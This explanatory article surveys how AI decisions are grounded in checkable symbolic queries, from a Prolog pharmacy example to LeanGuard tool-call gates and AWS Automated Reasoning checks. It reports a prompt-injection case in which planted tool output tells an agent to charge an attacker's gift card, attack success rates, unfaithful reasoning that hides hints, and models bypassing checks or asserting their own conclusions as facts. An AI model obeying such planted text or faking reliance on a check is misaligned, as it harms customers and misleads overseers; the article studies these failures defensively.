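# Grounding high-stakes AI decisions in checkable symbolic queries

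## What does it mean to route a decision through a symbolic query?

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. It can answer questions about medicine, tax or law from what it absorbed in training, called its parametric memory, but nobody can inspect that memory to find the source of a given answer. Where wrong answers have serious consequences, some engineers therefore let the model make an important claim or take an important action only if the result of a formal query to an explicit collection of facts and rules supports it.

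A symbolic store is a collection of information written in a formal language, which people can read, correct and audit. A symbolic query is a question whose answer follows from the store by fixed rules. A solver works out the answer. It might be a database engine, an interpreter for Prolog (a programming language based on logic) or an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. The store, query language and solver make up the symbolic layer. A person or a system must also translate ordinary language into the language of the store, a step called formalization. Systems that combine neural networks with a symbolic layer belong to "neuro-symbolic AI". Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* that high-stakes uses need such systems because current governance standards mostly verify an organisation's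 procedures and leave open whether a particular decision was correct.

### A pharmacy with three facts

Take an invented pharmacy assistant. A language model reads incoming prescriptions, and it may approve one only after querying a table of drug interactions. (A query can sit elsewhere in a system; here it is a gate directly in front of the approval.) Maria already takes drug A and drug C, and her doctor has now prescribed drug B. The store holds three facts and one rule:

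```
takes(maria, drug_a).
takes(maria, drug_c).
interacts(drug_a, drug_b).

conflict(Patient, New) :-
    takes(Patient, Current),
    interacts(Current, New).
```

Capitalised words are variables, the sign `:-` means "if", and the comma between the two conditions means "and". In English, the rule is that a patient has a conflict with a new drug if the patient currently takes some drug and that drug interacts with the new one. The model turns the prescription into a query:

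```
?- conflict(maria, drug_b).
```

The solver reasons backwards from the question to the facts.

1. It matches the query against the conclusion of the rule, which sets `Patient` to Maria and `New` to drug B. Two smaller questions remain: what does Maria take, and does it interact with drug B?
2. It goes through the facts in order and finds that Maria takes drug A, so `Current` becomes drug A.
3. It looks for `interacts(drug_a, drug_b)` and finds it. The conflict follows, and the gate blocks the approval.

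If we delete the third fact and run the same query, steps 1 and 2 go as before, but step 3 finds nothing. The solver backs up, tries drug C instead, and finds no interaction between drug C and drug B either. It has no options left, so Prolog prints `false`. What the assistant should do next depends on how its designers interpret `false`, and nothing in the store determines which interpretation is right.

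### "No interaction" or "unknown"

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that is not in the store or implied by its contents is treated as false. The answer is then "no interaction", and the assistant approves drug B. Under the open-world assumption, a statement is unknown if the store's contents imply neither it nor its negation. The assistant then has no grounds to approve drug B, so it should abstain and pass the prescription to a pharmacist.

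The distinction goes back to Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). His example of a sensible closed world is an airline timetable. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, then it does not. He also shows that the open-world reading can look odd. Under it, a table of which teachers teach which students gives no answers to the question "who does not teach student B?", because the table lists only who does teach whom. Getting an answer would require writing down every negative fact, and negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones.

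In symbols, if D is the store and D ⊬ A means that the simple statement A does not follow from D, the closed-world assumption replaces D with

D ∪ { ¬A : D ⊬ A },

the store together with the denial of everything it fails to imply. Reiter proves that under this convention every query gets a definite answer. For a safety gate that is an uncomfortable theorem, since it leaves no room for "I don't know". He is explicit about the price: the convention presumes total knowledge of the domain, with no gaps. It can even produce contradictions. Suppose the store recorded that drug A *or* drug C interacts with drug B, because a patient on all three fell ill and nobody knows which was to blame. Neither interaction follows on its own, so the convention denies both, against the record. Stores whose rules each have a single definite conclusion, as in Prolog, escape the contradiction, though only because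 they cannot express that kind of doubt in the first place.

Real drug interaction databases look incomplete. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, checked 130 hospital prescriptions against three widely used databases. Together the databases listed 1,143 interacting pairs of drugs, of which 69.9% appeared in only one database and 9.36% in all three. Some of that disagreement is surely about which minor interactions to list, so it does not follow that each database misses hundreds of dangerous pairs. But a pair's absence from any one of them is weak evidence that the two drugs are safe together.

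Commercial products also disagree on how to read a missing record. Suciu, Ardelean and colleagues (2024) compared two online checkers in *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases*. The lowest label is "Unknown" on one and "0 Interaction Found" on the other. The researchers scored both labels as zero, which is reasonable for measuring agreement but would be risky in a gate. The open-world alternative is laborious because the store would need an explicit statement of safety for every pair it clears, and the 137 heart drugs in this study alone form 9,316 pairs.

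### What the solver guarantees

A solver is logically sound if it derives only what follows from the store. This does not guarantee that its answers are true. If a clerk enters a false interaction between drug C and drug B, a sound solver will derive a false conflict. "No conflict" also does not follow from Maria's three facts and one rule alone. It follows only under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything that can't be derived from the store as false. The soundness of a negative answer therefore depends on an assumption about the world that the solver cannot test.

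Completeness is the converse property: a complete solver derives everything that follows. Prolog is not complete, and the pharmacy can show why. Interactions run both ways, so a careful pharmacist might add this rule above the facts:

```
interacts(X, Y) :- interacts(Y, X).
```

Ask whether drug B interacts with drug A. The answer plainly follows from the store. But Prolog tries statements in the order in which they stand, so it applies the new rule, swaps the drugs, applies the rule again, swaps them back, and never reaches the fact that would have ended the search. A system that reads the resulting timeout as "no conflict found" has turned a programming nuisance into a wrong approval. (Completeness of the solver is a separate matter from completeness of the store. A perfect solver over Maria's shortened table still finds nothing.)

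### Three ways for the gate to mislead

A coverage gap is a fact, rule, exception or concept that the decision needs and the store lacks. The deleted interaction is a missing fact. The swapping rule was a missing rule until the pharmacist added it. Without that rule, a patient who takes drug B and is prescribed drug A passes the check, even though the table contains the interaction. If the interaction matters only above a certain dose, the store lacks an exception. If nothing in the store represents kidney function, it lacks a concept, and nobody can write a query about kidney function in the store's language.

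A bypass is a decision that doesn't actually depend on the symbolic query, whether or not the system ran one. The assistant might approve drug B because its parametric memory strongly associates the drug with Maria's illness, then send the query as a formality. Or it might receive the answer "conflict" and approve the drug anyway. A bypass is hardest to notice when parametric memory and the query give the same answer, because the record then looks exactly as it should. To detect it, one would have to change the store and see whether the decision changes.

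False assurance is confidence in a decision beyond what the check behind it established. Suppose a pharmacist sees "Interaction check passed" on the screen, concludes that drug B is safe for Maria, and hands over the box. The check established only that these rules derived no conflict from this table for the query the model wrote. Even if drug B is harmless to her, the assurance is false because the pharmacist was more confident than the check justified.

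### Retrieved documents and written reasoning

Two better-known techniques are also meant to show where an answer came from. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches passages and the model writes an answer that cites them. Our assistant would fetch the leaflet for drug A and write "no known interaction with drug B", with a footnote. An auditor can read the leaflet and judge whether it supports the sentence, but cannot see whether the leaflet had any part in producing it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) raises the concern that a model may answer from parametric memory and then add a citation that is plausible, or even correct, but played no causal role in the answer.

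Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether a model's citations show what its answer was based on. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set built from other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. Citations that can be moved this way are poor evidence of what an answer was based on. However, the figures measure how often the added words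 moved a citation, which is not quite the share of ordinary citations that are false, and larger models may behave differently.

The other technique is to read the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. An auditor may find errors in this text, but it can leave out what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions given to 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The text can also contain steps that had no effect on the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model many times from each point in its reasoning to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the final answer. Of two similar-looking moments of self-doubt in one geometry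 solution, one left that chance unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models acting as judges could only imperfectly identify the important steps from the wording.

A correct answer also doesn't show that the steps before it are valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every line. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation. More than half of those derivations had correct syntax and arithmetic and were wrong only about which quantities depended on which. These were tiny models on a toy task, and the experiment does not reveal what they computed internally, but it does show how much a casual reader of such reasoning could miss. Written reasoning can still be useful to a monitor, which may need only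 a rough correlation between the text and bad behaviour, but it is a weak basis for certifying a single prescription.

With a symbolic query, an auditor has more to inspect, because the store, the query and the derivation are all readable. Anyone can rerun the query, delete a fact and see how the answer changes, or correct an entry and know which later answers it will affect. Guo and colleagues stress that the computation itself produces the steps of such a record as a by-product, whereas explanations built afterwards may not match what the system did. That computation is the solver's, however. The derivation shows exactly how the solver got from the store to the answer, but not why the model chose that query or whether the answer influenced the model at all.

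### From the British Nationality Act to language models

The symbolic half of the design is decades old. According to Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, the first and best-known attempts to put legislation into logic came from Imperial College London, the most famous being *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into Prolog-style rules without expert legal help. A subset of about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory; the team estimated that the complete Act would take about 500. The program prompted the user for facts, such as where Peter was born and who his father was. The user could type "why" to see the reason for a question and "how" to see the rules behind a conclusion. The program left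 vague conditions such as "good character" for people to judge. COHUBICOL's profile *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* identifies this as a legal weakness, because only courts and tribunals can settle what such terms mean, and a user's guess may not match their interpretation.

The closed-world assumption caused trouble there too. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows the contrary. If both parents are unknown, a solver that treats failure to prove as falsehood cannot show that the child has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the child has none. It then takes the contrary as shown and withholds citizenship from the infant the clause protects. Sergot and colleagues noticed this and had the program ask the user about the parents instead. Whether a gap in the store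 lets something through, as in Maria's case at the pharmacy, or takes something away, as in the infant's, depends on where the "not" stands in the rule.

Programs like this one needed people to write every rule, which may not be possible in every field, and users to answer in the program's terms. Language models can translate plain English into formal rules and facts. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) presents a tax system in which a model reads statutes and a taxpayer's circumstances in plain English and writes a Prolog program, which a standard Prolog engine then runs. If the program fails to run, or is still running after ten seconds, the system gives no answer. In another version, people supply the formal statutes and the model translates only the facts of the case.

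That makes the old method much less work to apply, but trust in the result now depends on the translation, because the solver works only from the formal statements and not from the English sentence behind them. Sergot and colleagues noted, when the translator was still a student with a copy of the Act, that one can demand a rigorous proof of whatever follows from the axioms but has no comparably rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves.

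## Where in a system can the query be placed?

The pharmacy assistant ran its query just before an approval. The solver could instead produce the answer itself, leaving only translation to the model. It could also check an answer the model has already written, or be one of several tools the model may or may not call. The same store and solver give a different guarantee in each position, because the position determines what reaches the solver and what happens to its result.

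### The query produces the answer

The user asks a question in plain English. The model translates the details into facts, the solver derives a result from those facts and a set of rules, and the model puts the result into a sentence. The tax system that writes Prolog programs works roughly like this. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested another such system on law, medical calculation and formal mathematics.

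One case comes from Chinese contract law. Chen and Zhou sign a form agreeing to conclude a service contract within thirty days, and at the deadline Chen refuses without cause. The question is whether Zhou may claim damages. The model reduces the story to four facts: the document is a subscription form, it promises a later contract, its parties and subject are clear, and one party refused to conclude that contract. The solver then applies three rules. The first three facts make the form a preliminary contract, the refusal breaches the duty that such a contract creates, and the breach entitles the other party, Zhou, to claim damages.

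If the solver is sound, that "yes" follows from the four facts and the three rules. Whether the system is right about Zhou's claim also depends on whether the model read the story correctly, whether people wrote the rules correctly, and whether the model's last sentence matches the solver's result. The solver prevents the model from skipping a step in the derivation. On 240 questions of this type, half of them with one link missing from the chain, the main model scored 84.6% by reasoning in words and 98.8% when the solver derived the answer from a single translation. A model that translates poorly loses this gain in accuracy. An older DeepSeek chat model scored 83.3% with the solver, slightly below the 84.6% it reached by reasoning over retrieved text.

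### The query checks a finished answer

Here the model answers first. Another component then picks out claims it can check and compares them with the store. Depending on the result, the system releases the answer, sends it back or withholds it. Amazon's answer checker does this with formal rules and an SMT solver.

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler check in a tool for exploring disputes as formal arguments. The tool's solver works out which conclusions survive the arguments against them. When a user asks about a lawsuit over who owns a baseball, for example, a model drafts a reply from the court's ruling and other documents. The server then checks that every quotation in the draft appears in the exact passages it gave the model. If the draft fails, the model writes a second one. If that also fails, the user sees a short notice instead.

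This guarantees that the quoted words occur in the source. The prompt includes an instruction to restate the solver's conclusions correctly, but the server checks only citations and quotations, not the sentences around them. With any check of this kind, an answer can pass because its most important claim never reached the solver.

### The query gates an action

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, such as programs that issue refunds or change bookings. They wrote the policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can also be used to prove theorems about programs. In their example, a customer wants to exchange an item. An attacker has planted text in a tool's output telling the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer, and the agent proposes to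 do so.

1. The host program intercepts the call before it reaches the tool.
2. An adapter, a program written for this particular shop, takes a snapshot of the shop's database and derives the facts that the policy needs, such as who owns the order and which cards are on the account.
3. The gate evaluates the policy on the call, those facts and a journal of earlier events. The customer has not confirmed and the card is not on the account, so it denies the call.
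4. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer. The customer confirms on a separate screen, the agent issues a new call, and the gate admits it.
5. The host enters the call in the journal before running the tool. If the connection then drops and nobody knows whether the exchange went through, a second attempt at a one-time operation fails the policy.

A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. If c is the context (the call, the facts and the journal) and P, R and F are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to it, then

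allow(c) ⇔ (some p ∈ P holds) ∧ (every r ∈ R holds) ∧ (no f ∈ F holds) ∧ (no rule fails to evaluate).

A call without a permit fails by default, and a broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement. The last condition covers missing data. If the program treated a blank status as false, a rule such as "the order has not shipped" would come out true, so LeanGuard treats the blank as an error and denies the call. That would not have protected Maria, because when an interaction table has no row for a pair, the lookup returns an ordinary "false", not an error.

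Rules can also refer to the past. Three operators express that a condition held at the previous relevant event, held at least once, or has held ever since some earlier event. A policy can therefore require the agent to have looked up the same order it is about to change.

Sankar and colleagues prove that whenever the program returns "allow", the context satisfies the formula above under an independently defined logic of events in time. Lean checks this proof when it builds the policy, so calls don't have to wait for a proof. In practice, the guarantee also depends on the adapter reporting the environment accurately and every consequential call passing through the gate. Under those conditions, the agent cannot make any change that the formal policy denies, even if it is confused or deceived.

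However, the formal policy is narrower than the written one because the team formalized only the parts that a gate on tool calls can enforce. A language model helped draft the rules, and people corrected them. If they left out or mistranslated a clause, the proof still succeeds.

### What LeanGuard achieved

The team tested five models on 278 tasks each from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Without the gate, at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids went through and changed something, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the gate, none did, but this follows from the design because the same rules define both the gate and the violation. Any loss of task success and the remaining failures are therefore more informative. Task success fell from 72.7% without the gate to 68.9% when a denial told the agent only that the call had not run. When the denial also named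 the failed rule, success was 70.9%, and that smaller drop could be due to chance.

A language model also judged the conversations against the *written* policy. It flagged 9.7% of them without the gate and 6.5% with the gate and its explanations. The team audited the 88 conversations flagged in the second case. In some, the judge was wrong because it could not see facts that the gate had. Others broke requirements that nobody had formalized, such as not transferring a customer to a human too early. A smaller group involved faulty records of what the customer had agreed to.

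DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, shows how much such results depend on the permissions in force. The gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because the test setup let agents read records but authorized no changes. Telecom is a fairer test because its legitimate tasks rarely change anything. Success on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Across DTap, 289 attacks still succeeded, all without the gate admitting a call that changed anything. The harm came from what the agent told people, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which a gate on actions does not check.

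LeanGuard can also look for a call that the policy would have allowed. Given the proposed arguments x and a finite list C of possible edits, it searches for

x′ ∈ C such that EditOK(x, x′) holds and the gate would allow the call with x′.

EditOK defines which edits count as preserving what the user wanted. If an agent has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and proposes to spend another 70, the search can return 40 and a proof that the policy allows it. So far the team has run the search only on recorded denials. Of 1,613 denials, 252 were caused by argument values, and the search repaired 88 of those, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of the repairs (64) sent a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that the policy allows such a refund, but the assumption that the customer would accept it there depends on EditOK, which a person has defined. In 22 cases the agent later made the same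 correction on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, so many of the edits were probably sensible.

### What the gate has to know

A gate can check a call only if the call's effects can be determined. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. Only the first upload should be allowed. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records the effects, and keeps them only if the policy allows them. LeanGuard instead denies commands whose effects it cannot determine, including 2,728 general shell commands on DTap.

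Observing a system more closely means trusting more components. Sistla and colleagues list the ones their gate depends on: the operating system's kernel, the program that records system calls, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, the step that infers actions from the recording, and Lean itself. A fault in any of them could defeat the gate while leaving every proof intact. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the value of rules about past events depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. Human approvals are also inputs that have to be trusted. The gate in *Agenra* (2026) verifies that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not check the reviewer's judgement.

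### Calls to tools that do not exist

Agents sometimes call a tool that is not installed, or give a real tool arguments it does not accept. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) proposes checking each call against the registry, which lists the agent's tools and the arguments each one takes. The check rejects any call whose tool is not listed or whose arguments do not fit. The closed-world assumption is safe here because the registry is a complete list of the agent's tools, just as Reiter's airline timetable is a complete list of flights.

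Iyer argues that this check must come before any gate. A gate looks up a tool's risk level and permissions in that tool's entry. An invented tool such as `wipe_disk` has no entry, so a gate that blocks only tools it recognises as dangerous would not stop it. The argument depends on the system running any call it has not rejected. LeanGuard instead denies calls by default, so it already contains a version of the check. On τ²-bench, 534 of the 1,702 calls it stopped named a tool without a permit.

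Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke such errors and counted 322 faulty calls. The models called invented tools 34 times when they wrote calls as free text, and 3 times when the programming interface enforced the tools' formats. Many of the other errors were values of the wrong type, such as "all of it" for an amount. The resolver rejects all 322, but only because it checks calls against the same registry that defines the errors. It also can't detect when a well-formed call is the wrong one. Of 400 scripted calls that gave one tool the arguments of another, 61 passed because the names and types happened to match.

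### Policies that need judgement

Some clauses do not reduce to database fields. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) gives the example of a fitness app whose messages must be under 18 words and must not be judgemental. Ordinary code can count the words, but a person or a model has to judge the tone. SCOPE turns a written policy into a program with three kinds of parts: exact functions that count or extract text, yes-or-no (or similar) questions that a small language model answers, and Python code that combines the results into a verdict. The questions are the learned predicates, and the Python code serves as the logic, though it is not a formal logic with a solver.

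A stronger model writes the program over several rounds. In each round, other model calls generate cases where the program might depart from the policy, and a "teacher" model labels them using the full policy. A case enters the training set only if the teacher's label matches the one intended by the model that wrote it. With the small model GPT-5.4-nano answering the questions, the programs scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on four tasks, while the same model given the whole policy at once scored between 0.38 and 0.60. The programs' verdicts also varied less between runs. On one task, two models running a compiled program changed 5–7% of their verdicts at least once in five runs, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 judging directly.

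A small model can be consistent but wrong, misjudging the same message in the same way every time. The code guarantees only how the answers are combined. If we put one such predicate among LeanGuard's requirements, the theorem would still hold as stated, but "the requirement holds" would now mean that the small model answered yes. An auditor could see which question decided a case but not why the model answered as it did. Mazza and Levi accept this limitation in order to cover policies that no solver can handle, and they say that correctness depends on the teacher's reading.

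*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) keeps the language model out of the running gate. The model extracts rules from the written policy once, and a program then checks each rule against the descriptions of the tools. The check found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One candidate turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a ban on all tools until the user had logged in, which could not work because it included the two tools that log users in. A rule that works but is too weak is harder to detect than one that cannot work. In a separate test on travel bookings, one such weak rule let through a calendar entry that an attacker had ordered.

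### The query is an optional tool

In the loosest arrangement, the model receives a description of the solver alongside its other tools. It decides whether to send a query, writes the query, reads the result and composes the answer. ABDA-NL offers its solver this way to coding agents such as Claude Code, which can open a dispute, change an assumption and have the solver recompute which conclusions still hold.

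The solver's reply still follows from the store, but in this arrangement the agent can bypass the solver. A log can show only whether the agent sent a query. To make the log a safeguard, a designer would have to add a rule that blocks answers without a supporting query, which would make the solver a gate again.

### Who may write to the store?

None of these guarantees covers whether the facts in the store are true. If the model can add to the store, it can supply the evidence for its own conclusion. Suppose that in the case of Chen and Zhou the model added "Zhou may claim damages" as a fact. The solver would return it with a valid derivation of no steps. An auditor who traced the answer to its source would find the model's own assertion, which came from its parametric memory. This can happen in practice. In CPUNeSy runs with a wide vocabulary, 20 of 477 translations led to wrong answers,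 and some of those 20 included the conclusion as a premise.

Li and colleagues address this problem by dividing the vocabulary. The model may state only the kinds of facts that no rule can conclude. For example, it may write that one party refused, but not that the form is a preliminary contract, because a rule decides that. Every such conclusion in the store must therefore have come from applying a rule. When the researchers added the target conclusion to 120 sets of facts, the barrier rejected all 120, as its design guarantees. In their original runs, only the prompt imposed the restriction, so nothing would have stopped a model from violating it.

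The barrier can still let false facts through, and it does not catch omissions. If an assistant enters Maria's drug C but leaves out drug A, it has added nothing forbidden, and the solver will find no conflict. Li and colleagues therefore had a model translate each case twice, and their system answered only when the two results agreed. For questions about contracts, another model call then compared each fact that contributed to the answer with the document. This check has limits, because a model tends to repeat its own kind of mistake when it checks its own kind of reading. With DeepSeek, the comparison withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had passed the agreement test, along with 51 correct ones. With another model, Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones.

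Other systems instead restrict where evidence can come from. Yu and colleagues' gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims. LeanGuard reads the database directly and lets each confirmation authorize one exact action, once. But the conversation still has to be turned into a record of consent, which a separate model call did in the τ²-bench experiments. The proof does not cover this step, and in one case the resulting approval did not preserve the customer's payment limit.

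In ABDA-NL, the model proposes a fact or rule, the tool shows it both as a sentence and in formal notation, and nothing enters the store until the user applies it. Bowers and colleagues extend this procedure to coding agents. The server never applies a proposal by itself, so the agent must review and apply it. Because one model is then confirming what another has written, an auditor should give that confirmation less weight than a user's.

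## How does checking an answer against formal rules work, and how often is an approval wrong?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, a program that compares a chatbot's finished answers with a formal version of a company's written policy. An airline could use it to check whether its chatbot gave a passenger correct information about a refund. An, Bayless and colleagues, almost all of whom work at AWS, explain in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* how the checker works and count how often it approves a wrong answer. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published a first version of the paper in November 2025, three months after the product went on general sale.

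### Turning a document into rules

The checker's symbolic store is a formal policy made of variables and rules. A variable stands for a concept in the document, such as whether an employee works full-time. It has a type (true or false, a number, or one value from a fixed list) and a description in plain English. A rule connects variables. This one comes from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*:

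```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

In this notation, each operator comes before the things it applies to, and `=>` means "if ... then". The rule therefore makes a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service eligible for parental leave.

A language model writes the first draft of the policy.

1. A program splits the document into passages.
2. The model picks out the statements in each passage that it can formalize and writes variables and rules for them. If the result contains an error such as bad syntax, the program sends it back with the reason.
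3. The program merges the pieces. It unifies variables whose texts are similar enough to suggest the same meaning, renames variables that share a name but seem to differ in meaning, and drops duplicate rules.

A person may then correct the draft, though the service does not require it. Experts can read the rules in the formal notation, and everyone else can read them in English sentences. A program builds these sentences from fixed templates, so no language model can introduce errors into them. Another program warns of unused variables and contradictory rules. The solver can also produce scenarios that the rules permit, so that people can judge whether they could really happen. For example, the parental-leave rule on its own permits a part-time employee who started last week to be eligible for leave, because it doesn't specify who is ineligible. If an expert rejects that scenario, the draft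 is missing a rule.

Vetting gets harder as documents grow. An and colleagues obtained 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from 274 pages, and they concede that the rules are hard to read when there are many of them and they interact in intricate ways. AWS has since automated some of the repair work. One workflow in its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) works out what changes a policy needs to pass the customer's own tests. That saves labour, but the customer then needs other tests to learn whether the policy is any good, because the software adjusted it to pass the original ones.

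### Three translations of every answer

Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that she is full-time and has been with the company for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. Three language models independently translate this exchange into a premise P (the facts of the case) and a conclusion C (the claim to check). Here P is `isFullTime` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and C is `eligibleForParentalLeave`. The translation depends heavily on the variable descriptions. If the description of `tenureMonths` does not explain that users often give their service in years, a model may fail to convert "2 years" to 24.

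The solver then measures how far the translations agree. If there are k translations and ⊨ means "implies", the agreement score of a pair is

score(P, C) = (number of translations T with T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / k.

The first condition requires a translation to imply "if P, then C". The second excludes translations that contradict P, because they would meet the first condition for any C. Two translations can differ in wording and still agree, because the solver compares what they imply. By default, all three translations must agree before the checker continues.

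Three models can agree on the same mistake. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* that when a faithful and an unfaithful translation had the same solver verdict, ranking them by agreement among five translations put the faithful one higher about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### The verdicts

With M for the formal policy, the checker goes through these conditions from top to bottom and reports the first that holds.

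| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long to process |
| Translation ambiguous | The agreement score is below the threshold |
| No translations | The models cannot express the text in the policy's variables |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P: the policy rules out the premise |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C: the policy and the premise rule out the conclusion |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C: the conclusion follows |
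| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows from M ∧ P |

Only Valid is an approval. The order of the logical tests matters because a contradiction implies every statement. If M and P contradict each other, M ∧ P implies both C and ¬C, so a checker that tested for Valid first would approve any answer.

The Prolog pharmacy had no Satisfiable result. Because the checker uses the open-world assumption, its results depend on how complete the rules are. In an example in AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, a policy grants leave after a year of service, and the claim that somebody qualifies after three months is Invalid. A one-way rule like the one above would leave that claim Satisfiable until someone added that nobody else is eligible.

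An answer that contains several claims gets the worst of their results, and a Valid result covers only what the models managed to translate. The checker also blocks nothing. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it works in "detect mode only", which leaves the customer's own software to decide what to do with each result. (AWS Greenlight, a related service for agents that AWS released in preview in December 2026, does block forbidden tool calls, as Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, reports.)

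### A park ticket for $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented park. Admission is $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but every discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half of the resulting fee in credits. Each credit is worth $1 but costs $0.60, and credits come in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend.

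A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough. It is enough if she buys 15 credits, although the obvious calculation supports the chatbot's answer.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost of the credits | none | $9.00 |
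| Remainder in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

She is 35 cents short without credits, but using them gets her in with 6 cents left, even though the discount is smaller. No other number of credits works, because ten would bring the total to $37.54 and twenty would exceed half of the fee.

In the paper's example, all three translations agree, and the solver returns Satisfiable. It gives one case where the visitor has 15 credits and gets in, and another where she has none and doesn't. The formal policy treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, so the solver can establish only that the chatbot's answer holds for some visitors and fails for others. Most people would call the answer wrong, since nothing prevents her from buying the credits. The checker withholds approval even without that conclusion,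 and the two cases show that the answer overlooked the credits.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, both judged the chatbot's answer correct. Each considered credits but dismissed them because their discount was smaller, without calculating the price. This is one example chosen by the people who built the checker, so any estimate of how often such errors occur has to come from their benchmark.

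### Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions

The benchmark draws on ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about 59 documents. The answers often hold only under stated conditions. Of the benchmark's 563 items, 377 are right answers from ConditionalQA, and 172 are wrong answers that the team made by altering right ones: 56 omit a necessary condition, 112 contradict the document, and 4 merge incompatible answers. The other 14 items come from questions that the documents do not answer. The team checked each item three times because language models vary from run to run, which gave 1,689 decisions. A language model had written the formal policies, and no person had corrected them.

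| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Wrong answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

Three measures come out of these four numbers, and they give very different impressions.

approval soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

precision = 169/(169 + 10) = 94.4%

recall = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

The first measure, which An and colleagues call "soundness", is a success rate on a test and is unrelated to the logical soundness of a solver. It means that 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals. The precision figure means that about 1 in 18 of the answers the checker approved was wrong, and the recall figure means that it approved roughly one in seven of the right answers. The team ran each item three times, so the ten errors may come from as few as four items, which makes all the figures that depend on them uncertain.

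Approval soundness is high partly because it counts every refusal as a success, including the 962 refusals of right answers. A checker that approves nothing makes no wrong approvals, so it scores 1 − 0/1,689 = 100%. A checker that approves everything scores 67%, because two thirds of the answers were right. A program that approved 3% of answers at random would, on average, just meet the paper's 99% target. Automated Reasoning checks does much better than chance. If it had picked its 179 approvals at random, about 59 of them would have been wrong.

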